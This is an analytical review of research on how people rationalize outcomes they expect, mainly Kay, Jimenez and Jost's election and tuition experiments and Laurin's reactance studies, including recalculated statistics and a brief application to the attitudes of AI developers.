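# How people rationalize outcomes they believe are inevitable

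## What it means to rationalize an outcome that seems inevitable

People who expect an outcome sometimes come to judge it more favourably, even when they opposed it. For example, suppose a voter dislikes a presidential candidate. In September she thinks the race is even, and she can list what would go wrong if he won. By late October he is well ahead in every forecast, and she starts to think that he does have some experience, that his advisers seem sensible, and that four years is not so long, though she has learned nothing new about him except his odds. Social psychologists call this anticipatory rationalization: before an outcome happens, people adjust how desirable they find it to match how likely it seems.

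Researchers have seen something similar after elections. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, cite a study of the 1994 race for governor of Texas, in which Democrats rated George W. Bush more favourably after he won than before. Liking for Ronald Reagan also rose just after his victory in 1980, and liking for Jimmy Carter fell. But by then voters had also seen how each man took the result and how the press covered him, which could also have changed their opinions. The anticipatory claim, that people begin to adjust before a candidate has won, is bolder.

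Some arguments about AI also use a version of this idea, claiming that AI builders (the researchers, engineers and executives who develop the most capable systems) worry less about the dangers of advanced AI because they believe it will arrive whatever anyone does. Most of the evidence that people rationalize inevitable outcomes comes from studies of elections, tuition fees and traffic rules. How well it applies to AI builders depends largely on what exactly changed in those studies, and on whether the same thing would have to change in an AI company.

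### Likelihood, desirability and risk concern

*Belief formation, organization, and change* (Wyer and Albarracin, 2005) treats a belief as an estimate of probability, which a person can express on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attitude as a response to something on a range from unfavourable to favourable. A person's estimate of how probable an outcome is (its perceived likelihood) is therefore a belief, and her judgment of how good or bad it is (its desirability) is an attitude.

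A formula by the psychologist Martin Fishbein helps to show why the two should normally be independent. It predicts an attitude from the sum

A = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + …

where each b is the strength of the belief that the thing has a certain attribute or consequence, and each e is how good or bad that consequence would be. Suppose the voter expects two things of the candidate if he wins: a tax law she hates (b = 0.9, e = −3) and a competent cabinet (b = 0.2, e = +2). Her attitude comes to −2.7 + 0.4 = −2.3. If she talks herself into thinking a competent cabinet much likelier, at 0.7, the total rises to −1.3. The chance that he wins appears nowhere in the sum. Unless his lead tells her something about what he would do in office, it gives her no reason to revise any of these numbers.

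Risk concern is a third quantity. It combines how probable and how severe a person judges a harm to be with her readiness to act against it. In the example, the voter's overall verdict has improved, but her opinion of the tax law has not changed. Similarly, an AI engineer could come to expect more medical breakthroughs from a future system while still thinking a catastrophe is just as likely as before. So even clear evidence that people come to view what they expect more favorably would not show that they fear it less, which would have to be measured separately.

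### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls an outcome inevitable may mean that it is certain to happen, that she cannot prevent it, or that nobody can. An outcome can be inevitable in one of these senses but not another. A candidate thirty points ahead on the eve of the vote is almost certain to win because of how people are expected to vote, but they could still stop him by voting the other way. A single voter has almost no power over a national election, even when it is a toss-up. A solar eclipse is inevitable in all three senses.

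Perceived inevitability, in the strict sense, is the belief that an outcome will happen whatever the people concerned do, as most of us believe of an eclipse. It is stronger than high perceived likelihood, and most experiments do not produce it. When Kay and colleagues told students that a tuition change had an 80 per cent chance of going ahead, they changed its perceived likelihood, but the students could still think that a protest might stop it.

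People who slide from "I can't prevent this" to "nobody can" may miss chances to act together. In Jacobin's *The Political Economy of Cognitive Dissonance* (2026), Peter Dorman argues that people often turn away from problems they feel powerless to change, and that the resulting denial weakens the solidarity they would need to change their situation. In an unsafe workplace, each worker may be right that a complaint from her alone would achieve nothing, even though all the workers together could shut the plant until the owner repairs it. Dorman offers an argument but no measurements, and denial differs from rationalization, since a worker who plays down a hazard does not come to like it. Still, the distinction between what one person can do and what a group can do applies fairly well to AI. One engineer's resignation may change very little even where an agreement among companies and governments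 would change a great deal.

### From cognitive dissonance to the rationalization postulate

Most research on rationalization starts from the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger (1962) argues that a person who knows things that do not fit together psychologically feels driven to make them fit, much as hunger drives her to eat, and that she may do it by changing her opinion, her behaviour or even her perception of the facts. In one well-known experiment, he and James Carlsmith put students through a dull, tiring hour and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that it had been fun. Afterwards, the students who got $1 thought better of the hour than those who got $20. Unlike $20, $1 was not enough reason to lie, so the students who got it had more inconsistency to resolve, and they did so by deciding that the hour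 had not been so bad.

The theory fits best where people have done something themselves. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) defines rationalization as concocting, after acting, the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. People seem to do this even when they only believe they have acted. In one experiment Cushman describes, researchers tricked people into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand, and those who thought they had picked Greece began to like it more. A voter who sees the candidate she opposes pulling ahead has made no such choice, and if anything is about to vote against him.

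Two results in Festinger's article make it hard to explain the rationalizing of a seemingly inevitable outcome as dissonance reduction. In an experiment by Jon Jecker, high-school girls chose one of two pop records as a gift, knowing there was a slight chance they would get both. Girls who then received only the record they had chosen raised their rating of it relative to the other one. Girls who rated the records again before learning what they would get showed no systematic change. Festinger concluded that the adjustment begins only after the decision is made and the outcome is clear, which would rule out adjusting in anticipation. In the other experiment, Elliot Aronson and Carlsmith kept four-year-olds away from their second-favourite toy for ten minutes. A mild threat of punishment made the toy less attractive to them. A severe threat made it more attractive on the whole, and so did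 carrying it out of the room, which suggests that being unable to have something is not enough to make it less appealing.

The dissonance experiments themselves are also in some doubt. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* reports that 39 laboratories repeated an experiment in which students write an essay against their own opinion. Students who wrote such an essay did shift their attitudes compared with students who wrote a neutral one. But it made no difference whether the experimenters had let them choose to write it, even though the theory gives choice a central role. One of the researchers told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that the attitude shift tends to support the theory's core hypothesis. That may be so, but the students might also have found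 some of their own arguments persuasive.

William and Claire McGuire proposed a principle that needs no choice at all. In their theory of thought systems, published in 1991, a person's beliefs and attitudes hang together, so that a change in one sends ripples through the others. Their rationalization postulate says that people cope with future events by bringing desirability into line with likelihood. One half is the sweet lemon: as an event becomes likelier, a person judges it better, and sees it as promoting more good consequences and preventing more bad ones. The other half, sour grapes, is named after Aesop's fox, who decided that the grapes she could not reach were unripe. As an event becomes less likely, a person judges it worse. Taken together the two halves predict a straight line,

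change in desirability = k × change in perceived likelihood, with k greater than zero,

and they predict it for events people want and for events they don't.

Of the two effects, the sweet lemon deserves more attention. Jon Elster and George Loewenstein suggested that people savour good events and dread bad ones more intensely as they grow likelier. For a welcome event, this gives the same prediction as the McGuires' postulate, that the event becomes less appealing as it becomes less likely. For an unwelcome event, dread would make it seem worse as it grows likelier, whereas rationalization would make it seem better. The case that matters for AI is an unwelcome event, a danger that people believe is coming.

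In their own test, the McGuires asked participants to list the consequences of various attractive and unattractive events and found no rationalization for either kind. Kay and colleagues suspect that the events were too dull for participants to rationalize (one was a rise in ticket prices for major sports events), and they used an election and a tuition bill in their own experiments instead. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, but it was made after the result was known, so its credibility depends on those later experiments.

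### Why a correlation cannot establish rationalization

Researchers had long known that people tend to expect what they like. In 1960 McGuire found a mean correlation of .40 between people's ratings of the truth and the desirability of 48 propositions, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. In 1975 Eiser and Eiser found a correlation of .54 for 39 possible future events. In 1983 Granberg and Brent reported an average correlation of .51 between expecting Reagan or Carter to win in 1980 and preferring him to his rival. These correlations are sizeable for survey research, and they are what we would expect if people rationalize.

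If people rationalize outcomes they expect, their ratings of how likely and how desirable an outcome is should be correlated. Wishful thinking, in which wanting an outcome makes it seem likelier, predicts the same correlation. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) raises a third possibility for elections, that what a voter knows about a candidate may make her both like him and think he will win. All three explanations can produce a correlation of the same size. With both judgements on a standard scale, the correlation is .5 if likelihood affects desirability with a strength of 0.5, or if desirability affects likelihood with that strength. It is also about .5 if neither affects the other but a common cause affects each with a strength of 0.71, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5. Surveying more people therefore cannot show which explanation is correct.

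Common sense sometimes suggests whether people's preferences shaped their expectations or the reverse. Krizan and Windschitl cite a survey of more than a thousand soccer fans, 93 per cent of whom expected their own team to win. Hardly any of them can have become fans that week because the team looked strong. The direction is less clear in the 1932 presidential election, when 93 per cent of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters and 73 per cent of Herbert Hoover's predicted that their candidate would win. Some of Roosevelt's supporters may well have warmed to him because they expected him to win.

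People who expect the outcome they want are not always biased. A runner who badly wants to win a race will train harder, so she has good reason to expect to do better. Krizan and Windschitl therefore restrict their review to outcomes that people cannot influence. AI builders are at least partly in the runner's position. If they want advanced AI and expect it soon, one explanation is that they are working on it.

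Wishful thinking, the rival explanation, is weaker than most people assume, at least in games of chance. In a 1951 experiment, children drew from packs in which one card in ten had a picture. Almost half of them expected to draw a picture when it would win them a point, and none did when it would lose them one. Pooling twelve samples of adults, Krizan and Windschitl found that the odds of predicting an outcome were about 2.3 times as high when people wanted it. But when researchers asked how probable the outcome was, or how confident people felt, the average effect over nine samples was practically zero. Someone may predict heads because she wants heads and still know that the chance is a half. Wyer and Albarracin are more impressed by wishful thinking. They find very little evidence for it within McGuire's own method but much stronger evidence elsewhere.

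Even if wishful thinking had only a weak effect, the correlations would not establish rationalization, because common causes could still explain them. An experiment could separate the explanations by changing how likely people think an outcome is, through means unrelated to its merits, and measuring whether they like it more. McGuire tried this in 1960, and desirability rose after he raised the apparent likelihood of a proposition. However, he did not separately test whether people upgrade what they dislike and downgrade what they like.

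There is one indirect reason to expect people to change their judgements of desirability more easily than their judgements of likelihood. Krizan and Windschitl point out that people who predict an event are restrained by knowing that the facts may soon prove them wrong. People who decide that a result would not be so terrible have no such restraint. By the same reasoning, people may also easily change their estimates of how likely a remote or unprecedented risk is, because nobody will check those estimates soon.

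### Five responses to an outcome that seems inevitable

Anticipatory rationalization is only one way people respond when an unwelcome outcome seems to be coming. They may show reactance, valuing a freedom more and opposing its restriction more strongly because it is under threat. They may fall into fatalism, the belief that nothing they do will affect the outcome. They may help bring the outcome about and use the replacement excuse, that someone else would do the same harm if they didn't. Or they may reconsider and realize they were wrong about the outcome.

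| Response | Desirability | Judged risk | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging it better (anticipatory rationalization) | Rises with perceived likelihood | Falls, or holds steady while the benefits seem larger | Opposition fades; support may follow |
| Resisting it harder (reactance) | Falls | Holds steady or rises | Opposition grows |
| Giving up while still judging it bad (fatalism) | Stays low | Stays high | Efforts to prevent it stop |
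| Disowning responsibility (replacement excuse) | Can stay low | Can stay high | The person takes part |
| Changing one's mind for good reasons | Follows new evidence about the outcome | Follows the same evidence | Fits the new judgement |

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone which of these is at work. An engineer who used to object to a project and has gone quiet might have come to like it, lost hope of stopping it, decided that her share of the blame is small, or heard a convincing answer to her objection. To tell the first three apart, a researcher would have to watch what she does and also ask her how good and how dangerous she thinks the outcome would be. People can also combine these responses, for example by feeling both helpless to stop an outcome and a little more cheerful about it.

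The last row is the hardest to tell from the first. A candidate's lead in the polls shows that millions of people find him acceptable, and a voter unsure of her own judgement may sensibly give that some weight. Critics of research on motivated reasoning have long argued that people can reach suspiciously convenient conclusions just by processing information in the ordinary way, without any motive, and Kunda (1990) took this objection seriously. She also held that people who want to reach a conclusion will do so only to the extent that they can build a reasonable case for it. If she was right, someone who has rationalized an outcome will have arguments ready, and some of them may be good.

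## Kay, Jimenez and Jost's experiments on expected outcomes

In two experiments, Kay and colleagues tried to change how likely people thought an outcome was, first with the 2000 presidential election and then with university tuition. They expected people to rationalize an outcome only if it mattered to them, a condition they call motivational involvement. People can meet this condition without being responsible for the outcome. For example, a student may care a great deal about her tuition even though she has no part in setting it.

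In 1982 Tom Pyszczynski reported a lottery study in which people who thought they had a good chance of winning found the prize more attractive than people who thought they had a poor chance, but only when the prize was large. He concluded that people devalue a prize they probably won't get so that losing will disappoint them less. That would explain sour grapes, but not why people would come to like something bad. Kay and colleagues suspected that the large prize had produced the effect because people cared about it, and that a large punishment might produce it too.

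The other result was that the McGuires found no rationalization, which Kay and colleagues attributed to dull events. Another possible reason is that the two teams used different measures. The McGuires counted the good and bad consequences that people listed, whereas Kay and colleagues asked people to rate how desirable an outcome was. People may raise a rating without thinking of new reasons for it, in which case the McGuires could have missed the effect even with more exciting events.

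### The election survey

In the week before the election of 7 November 2000, Kay and colleagues surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, in a Palo Alto shopping mall and on the Stanford campus. Of the 286 who disclosed their politics, 115 were Democrats, 83 were Republicans and 88 were independent, nonpartisan or undecided. The survey opened with an invented forecast, attributed to analysts at Stanford, Harvard, Gallup and the Brookings Institution who had supposedly predicted the last four presidential elections to within one per cent. In its five versions, Al Gore won by 51 to 43 or 49 to 45, the candidates tied at 47, or George W. Bush won by 49 to 45 or 51 to 43. People then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 (strongly undesirable) to 9 (strongly desirable).

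Republicans liked Bush more when the forecast favoured him and, more surprisingly, liked Gore more when it favoured Gore. Democrats also liked Gore more when the forecast favoured him. Their ratings of Bush rose with his chances too, but this trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .07, against the usual threshold of .05). Nonpartisans showed no reliable trend for either candidate. Party affected ratings far more than the forecast did.

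The size of these trends is easier to judge as a correlation between forecast and rating, which one can estimate from the published test statistics as

r = √(F / (F + df))

where F is the statistic for the trend and df is roughly the number of people in the group. For Republicans judging Bush, F was 16.37 and df was 78, so r is about .42. It is about the same for Republicans judging Gore. For Democrats it is about .23 for Gore and, working back from the p value, about .17 for Bush. The nonpartisans' trends come to about .13 for Bush and .11 for Gore, though F does not reveal which way they ran.

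The clearest contrast is between Republicans and everybody else. The trend for Democrats judging Bush is about as strong as the trend for nonpartisans, although Kay, Jimenez and Jost describe the first as a modest sweet lemon effect and the second as no rationalization. The three groups' responses to the forecasts differed significantly for Bush (p < .05) and nearly so for Gore (p < .07), but a strong response from Republicans alone could produce that result.

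The researchers had several doubts about this study. The election was exceptionally close and strange, nonpartisans may have cared about it as much as anyone, and they may have differed from partisans in other ways. Some people also handed their answers directly to a researcher and may have wanted to make a good impression. The most serious problem is that the forecast also showed how popular each candidate was, and people may think better of a candidate simply because he is popular.

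### The tuition experiment

For their second study, Kay and colleagues recruited 203 students from an introductory psychology class at Stanford, who answered anonymously in one session. Each student read that, given national trends and Stanford's finances, the university's trustees put the chance of a tuition change over the next three years at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. The change was either a rise or a cut, and either very large or small. About 17 students read each of the twelve versions. Students rated how desirable the change would be for them personally from 1 to 15, with 8 as neutral.

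This design removes two of the problems with the election survey. The trustees' estimate contained no information about what other students wanted. The researchers also decided who faced a large change and who faced a small one, so they didn't have to infer from party membership who cared about the outcome.

Students who read about a very large change, whether a rise or a cut, rated it as more desirable the more likely it was. For small changes, likelihood made no reliable difference. In the key test, the effect of likelihood depended on the size of the change (F(2, 191) = 5.82, p < .005). This interaction accounts for roughly 6 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors leave unexplained, a moderate effect. The pattern was much the same for rises and cuts, as the rationalization postulate predicts.

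Students who thought a large tuition rise was likely disliked it less than those who thought it unlikely, but they still disliked it. Students always rated cuts above rises. No student rated the same change twice, so the researchers inferred the shift by comparing groups. This is a good way to estimate an average effect, but it doesn't show how many students changed their views or whether they would have given the same answer a week later.

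An explanation that involves no rationalization also fits all the main results. If the trustees think a very large tuition rise is likely, a student might suppose that the university needs the money and that her education would suffer without it. If they think a very large cut is likely, she might suppose that Stanford can afford it, whereas she might expect an unlikely cut to do damage. Small changes would matter little either way. This explanation is somewhat strained, because the question was about the effect on the student personally, and a bill costs her the same however likely it was. But the researchers did not ask students what they inferred from the trustees' estimate, so the study does not rule it out.

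### Bandwagons, underdogs and dread

Several other theories predict how people's views of an outcome will change as it becomes more or less likely. They differ on the direction of the change or on whose views will change most.

| Theory | A welcome outcome becomes less likely | An unwelcome outcome becomes likelier | Who should move most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory rationalization | Judged worse | Judged better | People with a stake |
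| Bandwagon effect | Judged worse | Judged better | The uncommitted |
| Underdog effect | Judged better | Judged worse | Not specified |
| Savouring and dread | Judged worse | Judged worse | Not specified |
| Renewed commitment | Judged better | Not specified | The already committed |

The bandwagon effect is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from rationalization, because both predict that people will like a candidate more when that candidate is ahead. Kay and colleagues argue that news of a candidate's popularity should most easily sway people without a strong preference. In their survey, these people's views hardly changed, while Republicans' views changed a good deal. That counts against a pure bandwagon effect, though Democrats and nonpartisans differed too little for that comparison to help much. The tuition experiment is better evidence, since the students had no popular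 opinion to follow.

The results did not support the underdog effect, which predicts that people will shift towards the candidate who is behind. Neither group of partisans did. Festinger and others had argued that people sometimes respond with renewed commitment when the facts turn against a belief or a choice, and theories of scarcity and reactance also predict that something becomes more attractive as it becomes harder to get. Students told that a large tuition cut was unlikely should then have wanted it more, but they rated it lower. Theories of group rivalry predict that partisans in a tight race will disparage the other side, but Kay and colleagues found no sign of that.

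A large tuition rise seemed better to participants when its likelihood was 80 per cent than when it was 20 per cent. Elster and Loewenstein's account of dread predicts the opposite, and Kay and colleagues concluded that people did not appear to dread likely bad events.

I don't think that follows, because they never asked about dread.

They asked how desirable the rise would be if it happened, which measures how people judge the event rather than how much they dread it beforehand. A patient who will probably need an operation may lie awake dreading it and still tell her doctor that it wouldn't be so terrible.

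### Do people rationalize only what matters to them?

Kay and colleagues conclude that people rationalize an expected outcome only when they have a stake in it. They point out that Aesop's fox would have had no need to call the grapes sour if she had not cared about reaching them. In their experiments, only partisans' views varied with the forecasts, and students rationalized large tuition changes but not small ones. Pyszczynski's lottery and the McGuires' null result fit this conclusion.

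It is harder to show that rationalization requires a stake in the outcome than to show that having a stake encourages it. A small group may show no significant trend because there is none, or because the trend is too weak to detect in a group that size. In the tuition experiment, about 50 to 60 students judged small rises and about 40 judged small cuts, with each group spread over three levels of likelihood, so a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

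Even the small changes mattered somewhat to students. The researchers showed the same materials to a separate sample of 183 Stanford students and asked how much the change would affect them and the student body, and how much say students should have in it. On a scale from 1 to 9, very large changes averaged 6.53 and small ones 5.41, still above the midpoint of 5. If caring drives rationalization, we might expect students to rationalize small changes too, though somewhat less.

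The size of the change could matter for a simpler reason. A student who thinks a small rise is only slightly bad has less room to improve her rating. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate involvement from size in the tuition experiment. They note that this problem did not affect the election survey, just as the problem of other people's opinions did not affect the tuition experiment. That defence is fair, but it depends on the election survey showing a clear difference between partisans and nonpartisans, and the Democrats' ratings of Bush make that difference look rather weak.

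The experiments also don't show how caring about an outcome would produce the effect. The researchers offer two ideas that they didn't test. Following the McGuires, they suggest that a person's beliefs about things that matter to her are more tightly connected, so a change in one affects the others more. They also wonder whether sour grapes go with pessimism and sweet lemons with optimism.

AI builders would easily meet the condition of having a stake, since they have careers, money and often strong convictions tied up in advanced AI. But the partisans and students in these studies mostly knew which outcome they wanted, while many AI builders hope for some consequences of advanced AI and fear others. Neither experiment tested how people respond to an outcome they have such mixed feelings about.

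### Expecting an outcome without thinking it inevitable

The 183 students also rated how likely they thought the tuition change was. On a scale from 1 to 9, their answers averaged 4.26 when the trustees' estimate was 20 per cent, 4.63 when it was 50 per cent and 6.00 when it was 80 per cent. The estimates changed students' expectations only modestly, and raising the estimate from 20 to 50 per cent had hardly any effect.

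Students seem to have relied more on what they already knew about tuition than on the estimates they read. On average, they rated the likelihood of a rise at 6.24 and of a cut at only 3.64, a bigger gap than the one between students given the lowest and highest estimates. Since the estimates affected ratings of rises and cuts about equally, students who read that a rise was 80 per cent likely probably averaged a little over 7. They thought it would probably happen, but Kay and colleagues did not ask whether they thought anyone could prevent it.

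It's harder to know what people believed in the election survey, because the researchers do not report asking participants how likely they now thought each candidate was to win. An eight-point lead forecast by analysts who are never wrong by more than one point should make the result almost certain, but most people had presumably heard that the race was very close. Some may have believed the forecast completely and others may have ignored it.

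Neither study measured perceived inevitability, so it is risky to extend their results to it. People may treat certainty as different in kind from high probability, so the trend in the ratings at 20, 50 and 80 per cent may not continue to 100, where it would predict the most rationalization. Later experiments suggest that a restriction that is nearly but not quite certain can provoke resistance. Neither study put people in the position of an AI engineer who believes that nobody can stop advanced AI.

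### Whether the results would replicate

No one seems to have published a direct replication of either study. FORRT's database of replication attempts has a page for *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, the journal that published the 2002 paper. The page lists 24 studies from the journal, but that paper is not among them. The database may be incomplete, so a replication may still exist.

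Later work on related questions includes Kristin Laurin's *Inaugurating Rationalization*, which reports three field studies, one of them preregistered, of people whose circumstances were about to change. San Franciscans, for example, rationalized a ban on plastic water bottles more once it had taken effect. This supports the general idea that people make the best of new arrangements. It also suggests that anticipation accounts for only part of the adjustment, and that much of it may come when the change takes effect.

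Psychologists have tested a better-known kind of rationalization much more thoroughly. David Vaidis and colleagues recruited 4,898 people in 19 countries for the essay experiment in *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*. All but two of the laboratories used a tuition rise as the topic. Some students wrote in favour of the rise after being reminded that they could refuse, some were told to write in favour of it, and the rest wrote about other policies the university might consider.

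Students who received the reminder felt much freer to decline. But their support for the tuition rise went up by 1.00 point on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 0.97 among those who were simply told to write. The replication was based on an experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each group and found a very large effect of dissonance, about 2.4 standard deviations.

Defenders of the theory objected that the test of choice was unfair. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that even students who had no reminder rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students may have felt free enough to experience dissonance too, in which case both groups changed their minds for the same reason. Pauer and colleagues, in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), reanalysed the data by how free students said they felt, regardless of group. Among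 students who wrote in favour of the rise, only those who felt very free brought their attitudes into line with their essays.

In their reply, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that they have not disproved the theory of cognitive dissonance. But they found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory although people in the low-choice group had felt even freer. They also point out that the reanalysis shows only a correlation. Students with very strong opinions about tuition may feel less free when writing against them and also be less willing to change them, without either causing the other. This seems right, and it leaves the role of choice unsettled.

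The dispute over whether choice is essential to dissonance has limited bearing on anticipatory rationalization. Kay and colleagues' students did not write anything, choose anything or act against their own opinions. If choice is essential, that kind of dissonance can't explain why they came to object less to a likely tuition rise, and another explanation, such as the McGuires' theory, would be needed. If choice is not essential, the results are a little easier to reconcile with dissonance, but no better supported. A failure to replicate the effect of choice on dissonance would not be a failure to replicate Kay and colleagues' findings.

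One result of the replication is more relevant to expected outcomes. The students who wrote about other policies had also read that a committee was considering a substantial tuition rise. Their support for a rise was 0.47 points higher than in a survey they had taken at least a week earlier, which is what we'd expect if they had begun to rationalize it. But the shift could have come from answering the same question twice, or from the change of setting, since the first survey was mostly online and the second was in a laboratory. There was no comparison group that heard nothing about the committee. A study that added one, and varied how likely the rise was, would be a good test of the 2002 result.

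Sample size is the most worrying issue the exchange raises for anticipatory rationalization. Sleegers and colleagues found an average of about 17 people per group in 104 earlier essay studies. They calculate that a simple comparison needs 86 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. Kay and colleagues had about 17 students for each version of the tuition question, and about the same number of Republicans for each election forecast. The calculation does not apply exactly, because testing for a trend across several groups makes better use of the data than comparing two groups at a time. Still, small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effects they find, so the true effect of expecting a tuition rise or an opponent's victory may well be smaller than the one measured in these experiments.

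## When people accept a coming change and when they resist it

In Kay, Jimenez and Jost's experiments, people judged an unwelcome outcome more favorably when it seemed more likely. But news of a coming change can have the opposite effect, especially if the change would stop people from doing something they are used to. A smoker who hears that her city may ban smoking in parks might start to value smoking there more, and come to hate the idea of a ban she had barely thought about before.

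The psychologist Jack Brehm called this response reactance in 1966. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) describes his theory that people who feel something threatens their freedom enter an unpleasant state, which drives them to get that freedom back. They might break the rule, argue against it or want the forbidden thing more. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) divides more than fifty years of research on reactance into five overlapping waves, from tests of Brehm's theory to a recent return to the question of motivation. Schumpe and Leander note that some still doubt whether reactance is a motive at all, because researchers who try to measure the state directly mostly record people's anger and counterarguments.

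Theories of reactance and rationalization predict opposite responses to the same events. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) cites an early experiment by Brehm and others in which people who learned that they could not choose a certain record as a gift then rated it much more desirable. If they had rationalized, like Aesop's fox with the grapes it couldn't reach, they would have decided that the record wasn't very good. If a disliked rule becomes more likely, the McGuires' rationalization postulate predicts that people will object to it less, while reactance theory predicts that they will object more, because the threat to their freedom has grown.

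### The speed limit and the phone ban

Laurin and colleagues proposed that people rationalize a restriction when it is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent, and resist it otherwise. A law barring all elderly people from driving would be absolute, but not if it exempted some of them, still needed approval, was hard to enforce or might soon be repealed. The researchers thought this could explain why two bodies of research had contradicted each other for decades. Most studies of rationalization concerned events that had happened or definitely would, whereas people in studies of reactance could usually get around the restriction, for instance by buying a withheld record in a shop. However, earlier experiments by Kay, one of the researchers, don't fit this description, since they concerned a tuition change that was never more than 80 per cent likely.

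In the first of two studies, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. Some of the others read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them, and the researchers combined the answers into one score.

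Compared with the control group, students who read that the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably (standardized coefficient β = 0.26, p = .04), and students who read that it awaited a vote viewed them less favourably (β = −0.18, p = .06). Both results are borderline, with only about 25 students in each group. The evidence that the three groups differed in some way is stronger (p = .003).

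The differences came mainly from students who drove often. Among students one standard deviation above the average in driving frequency, the coefficients were 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the law awaiting a vote (p = .02 for each). Among those one standard deviation below the average, neither version made a reliable difference. This fits the idea that having a personal stake in a change strengthens both responses, since a speed limit matters little to someone who rarely drives.

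The students might also have been drawing sensible conclusions from what they read. A law sure to pass seems to have few opponents, which suggests that it is a good law, whereas a law that still faces a vote may have serious critics. To test this, Laurin and colleagues asked 258 US residents to read about the dangers of using a phone while driving. Some read nothing more, and the others also read about a planned ban that was certain, very likely or somewhat likely to take effect. Half of the participants read about the United States and the other half about India. Everyone then rated how important using a phone while driving was to them and how much it would bother them to be unable to.

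People who read that a ban on using a phone while driving was certain to take effect valued using one less if the ban was American than if it was Indian. For both uncertain bans, people valued it more if the ban was American. When there was no ban, the country made no difference. If people had simply inferred from the certainty of a ban that using a phone while driving is dangerous, the Indian ban should have affected them too, but the groups who read about India did not differ reliably from one another (p = .17).

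This clever design doesn't completely rule out inference. An American may reasonably think she can learn more about American roads from her own government's decision than from one in India. She might also start planning for a ban that is certain to affect her, and discover that she could manage without her phone.

The p values for some of the comparisons also seem too small. The article reports F statistics with three numerator degrees of freedom for comparisons of two groups, which have only one. The F values look right, because together they closely reproduce the overall result for the four American groups. The table gives recalculated p values for people who read about the United States.

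| Comparison with the group that read of no ban | F | Published p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain ban | 3.55 | .02 | .06 |
| Very likely ban | 2.77 | .04 | .10 |
| Somewhat likely ban | 5.46 | .001 | .02 |

The evidence that people accepted the certain ban, or resisted the very likely one, is therefore weaker than it appears in the article. But the difference between the two groups is well supported, and it is large for such a small change in wording. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 32 people, and those who read about the very likely ban valued using a phone about 0.9 standard deviations more than those who read about the certain one (F ≈ 12.6, p < .001).

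Laurin and colleagues expect their rule to have exceptions. They suspect people would not rationalize a restriction that was too sudden or abhorrent, such as a government announcement that the state will arrange all marriages from now on. They also suggest that whether people perceive a restriction as absolute matters more than whether it is. Their article doesn't report asking participants how certain they thought the law was, so we don't know how many believed nothing could stop it.

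### Reconciling the phone ban with the tuition rise

Laurin and colleagues' finding that the two uncertain phone bans provoked similar resistance does not show that likelihood makes no difference until a change is certain. People resisted the very likely ban about 0.17 standard deviations less than the somewhat likely one, which is the direction expected if they responded as students did to a large tuition rise. A difference that small could easily be chance, but with groups of 32, a study has a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

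It is harder to explain why people resisted a very likely ban at all. But Laurin and colleagues compared people who read about a ban with people who didn't, whereas every student in Kay and colleagues' tuition experiment read about a tuition change. Reading about a possible rise might have increased students' hostility to it, but by a little less among those who thought it likely. Kay and colleagues could not have detected this increase, because they had no group that read nothing about a change.

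A simple formula shows how both results could be true. Suppose that people resist a ban by a fixed amount r for as long as it is uncertain, and that they also rationalize it in proportion to its likelihood:

shift in favour of the ban = k × likelihood − r, with r falling to zero at certainty.

In the phone study, the shift was about +0.47 standard deviations for the certain ban, so k is 0.47. If "very likely" means 90 per cent, r has to be about 0.84 to produce the observed shift of −0.42. The shift of −0.58 for the somewhat likely ban then implies a likelihood of about 56 per cent, which is plausible for "somewhat likely". This shows that a gradual effect of likelihood is compatible with a jump at certainty. It isn't evidence that the formula is correct, because a formula this flexible would fit many other results too.

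If there is such a jump, one explanation is that people were defending a freedom. Reactance theory applies only to threatened freedoms, so it would predict resistance to a phone ban, which forbids something, but not to a tuition rise, which is just a bad outcome. In practice, the distinction is blurry. A student whose bill goes up can no longer do some of the things she had planned for the money, and may well feel that the university has taken something from her.

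### Decisions that people can still fight or undo

A different explanation is that people resist a change while they might still prevent it. The traffic laws that were still uncertain depended on a vote by officials, whom the public could in principle persuade. The students in the tuition study read only an estimate, which gave them no obvious way to intervene. This explanation would also account for why people stop resisting once a decision is final.

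According to Schumpe and Leander, Brehm later argued that people put the most energy into a goal when it is difficult but possible, and the least when it is very easy or impossible. If so, resistance should grow as a ban becomes harder to stop, then collapse once nobody can stop it. The phone study fits the predicted collapse but not the growth, since people resisted the very likely ban slightly less than the somewhat likely one.

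The election survey also fits this explanation poorly. In the week before the 2000 election, Republicans could still vote against Al Gore, yet they liked him more when a forecast put him ahead. Perhaps each felt that a single vote would not change the result, but none of these experiments measured what people thought they could do, alone or together.

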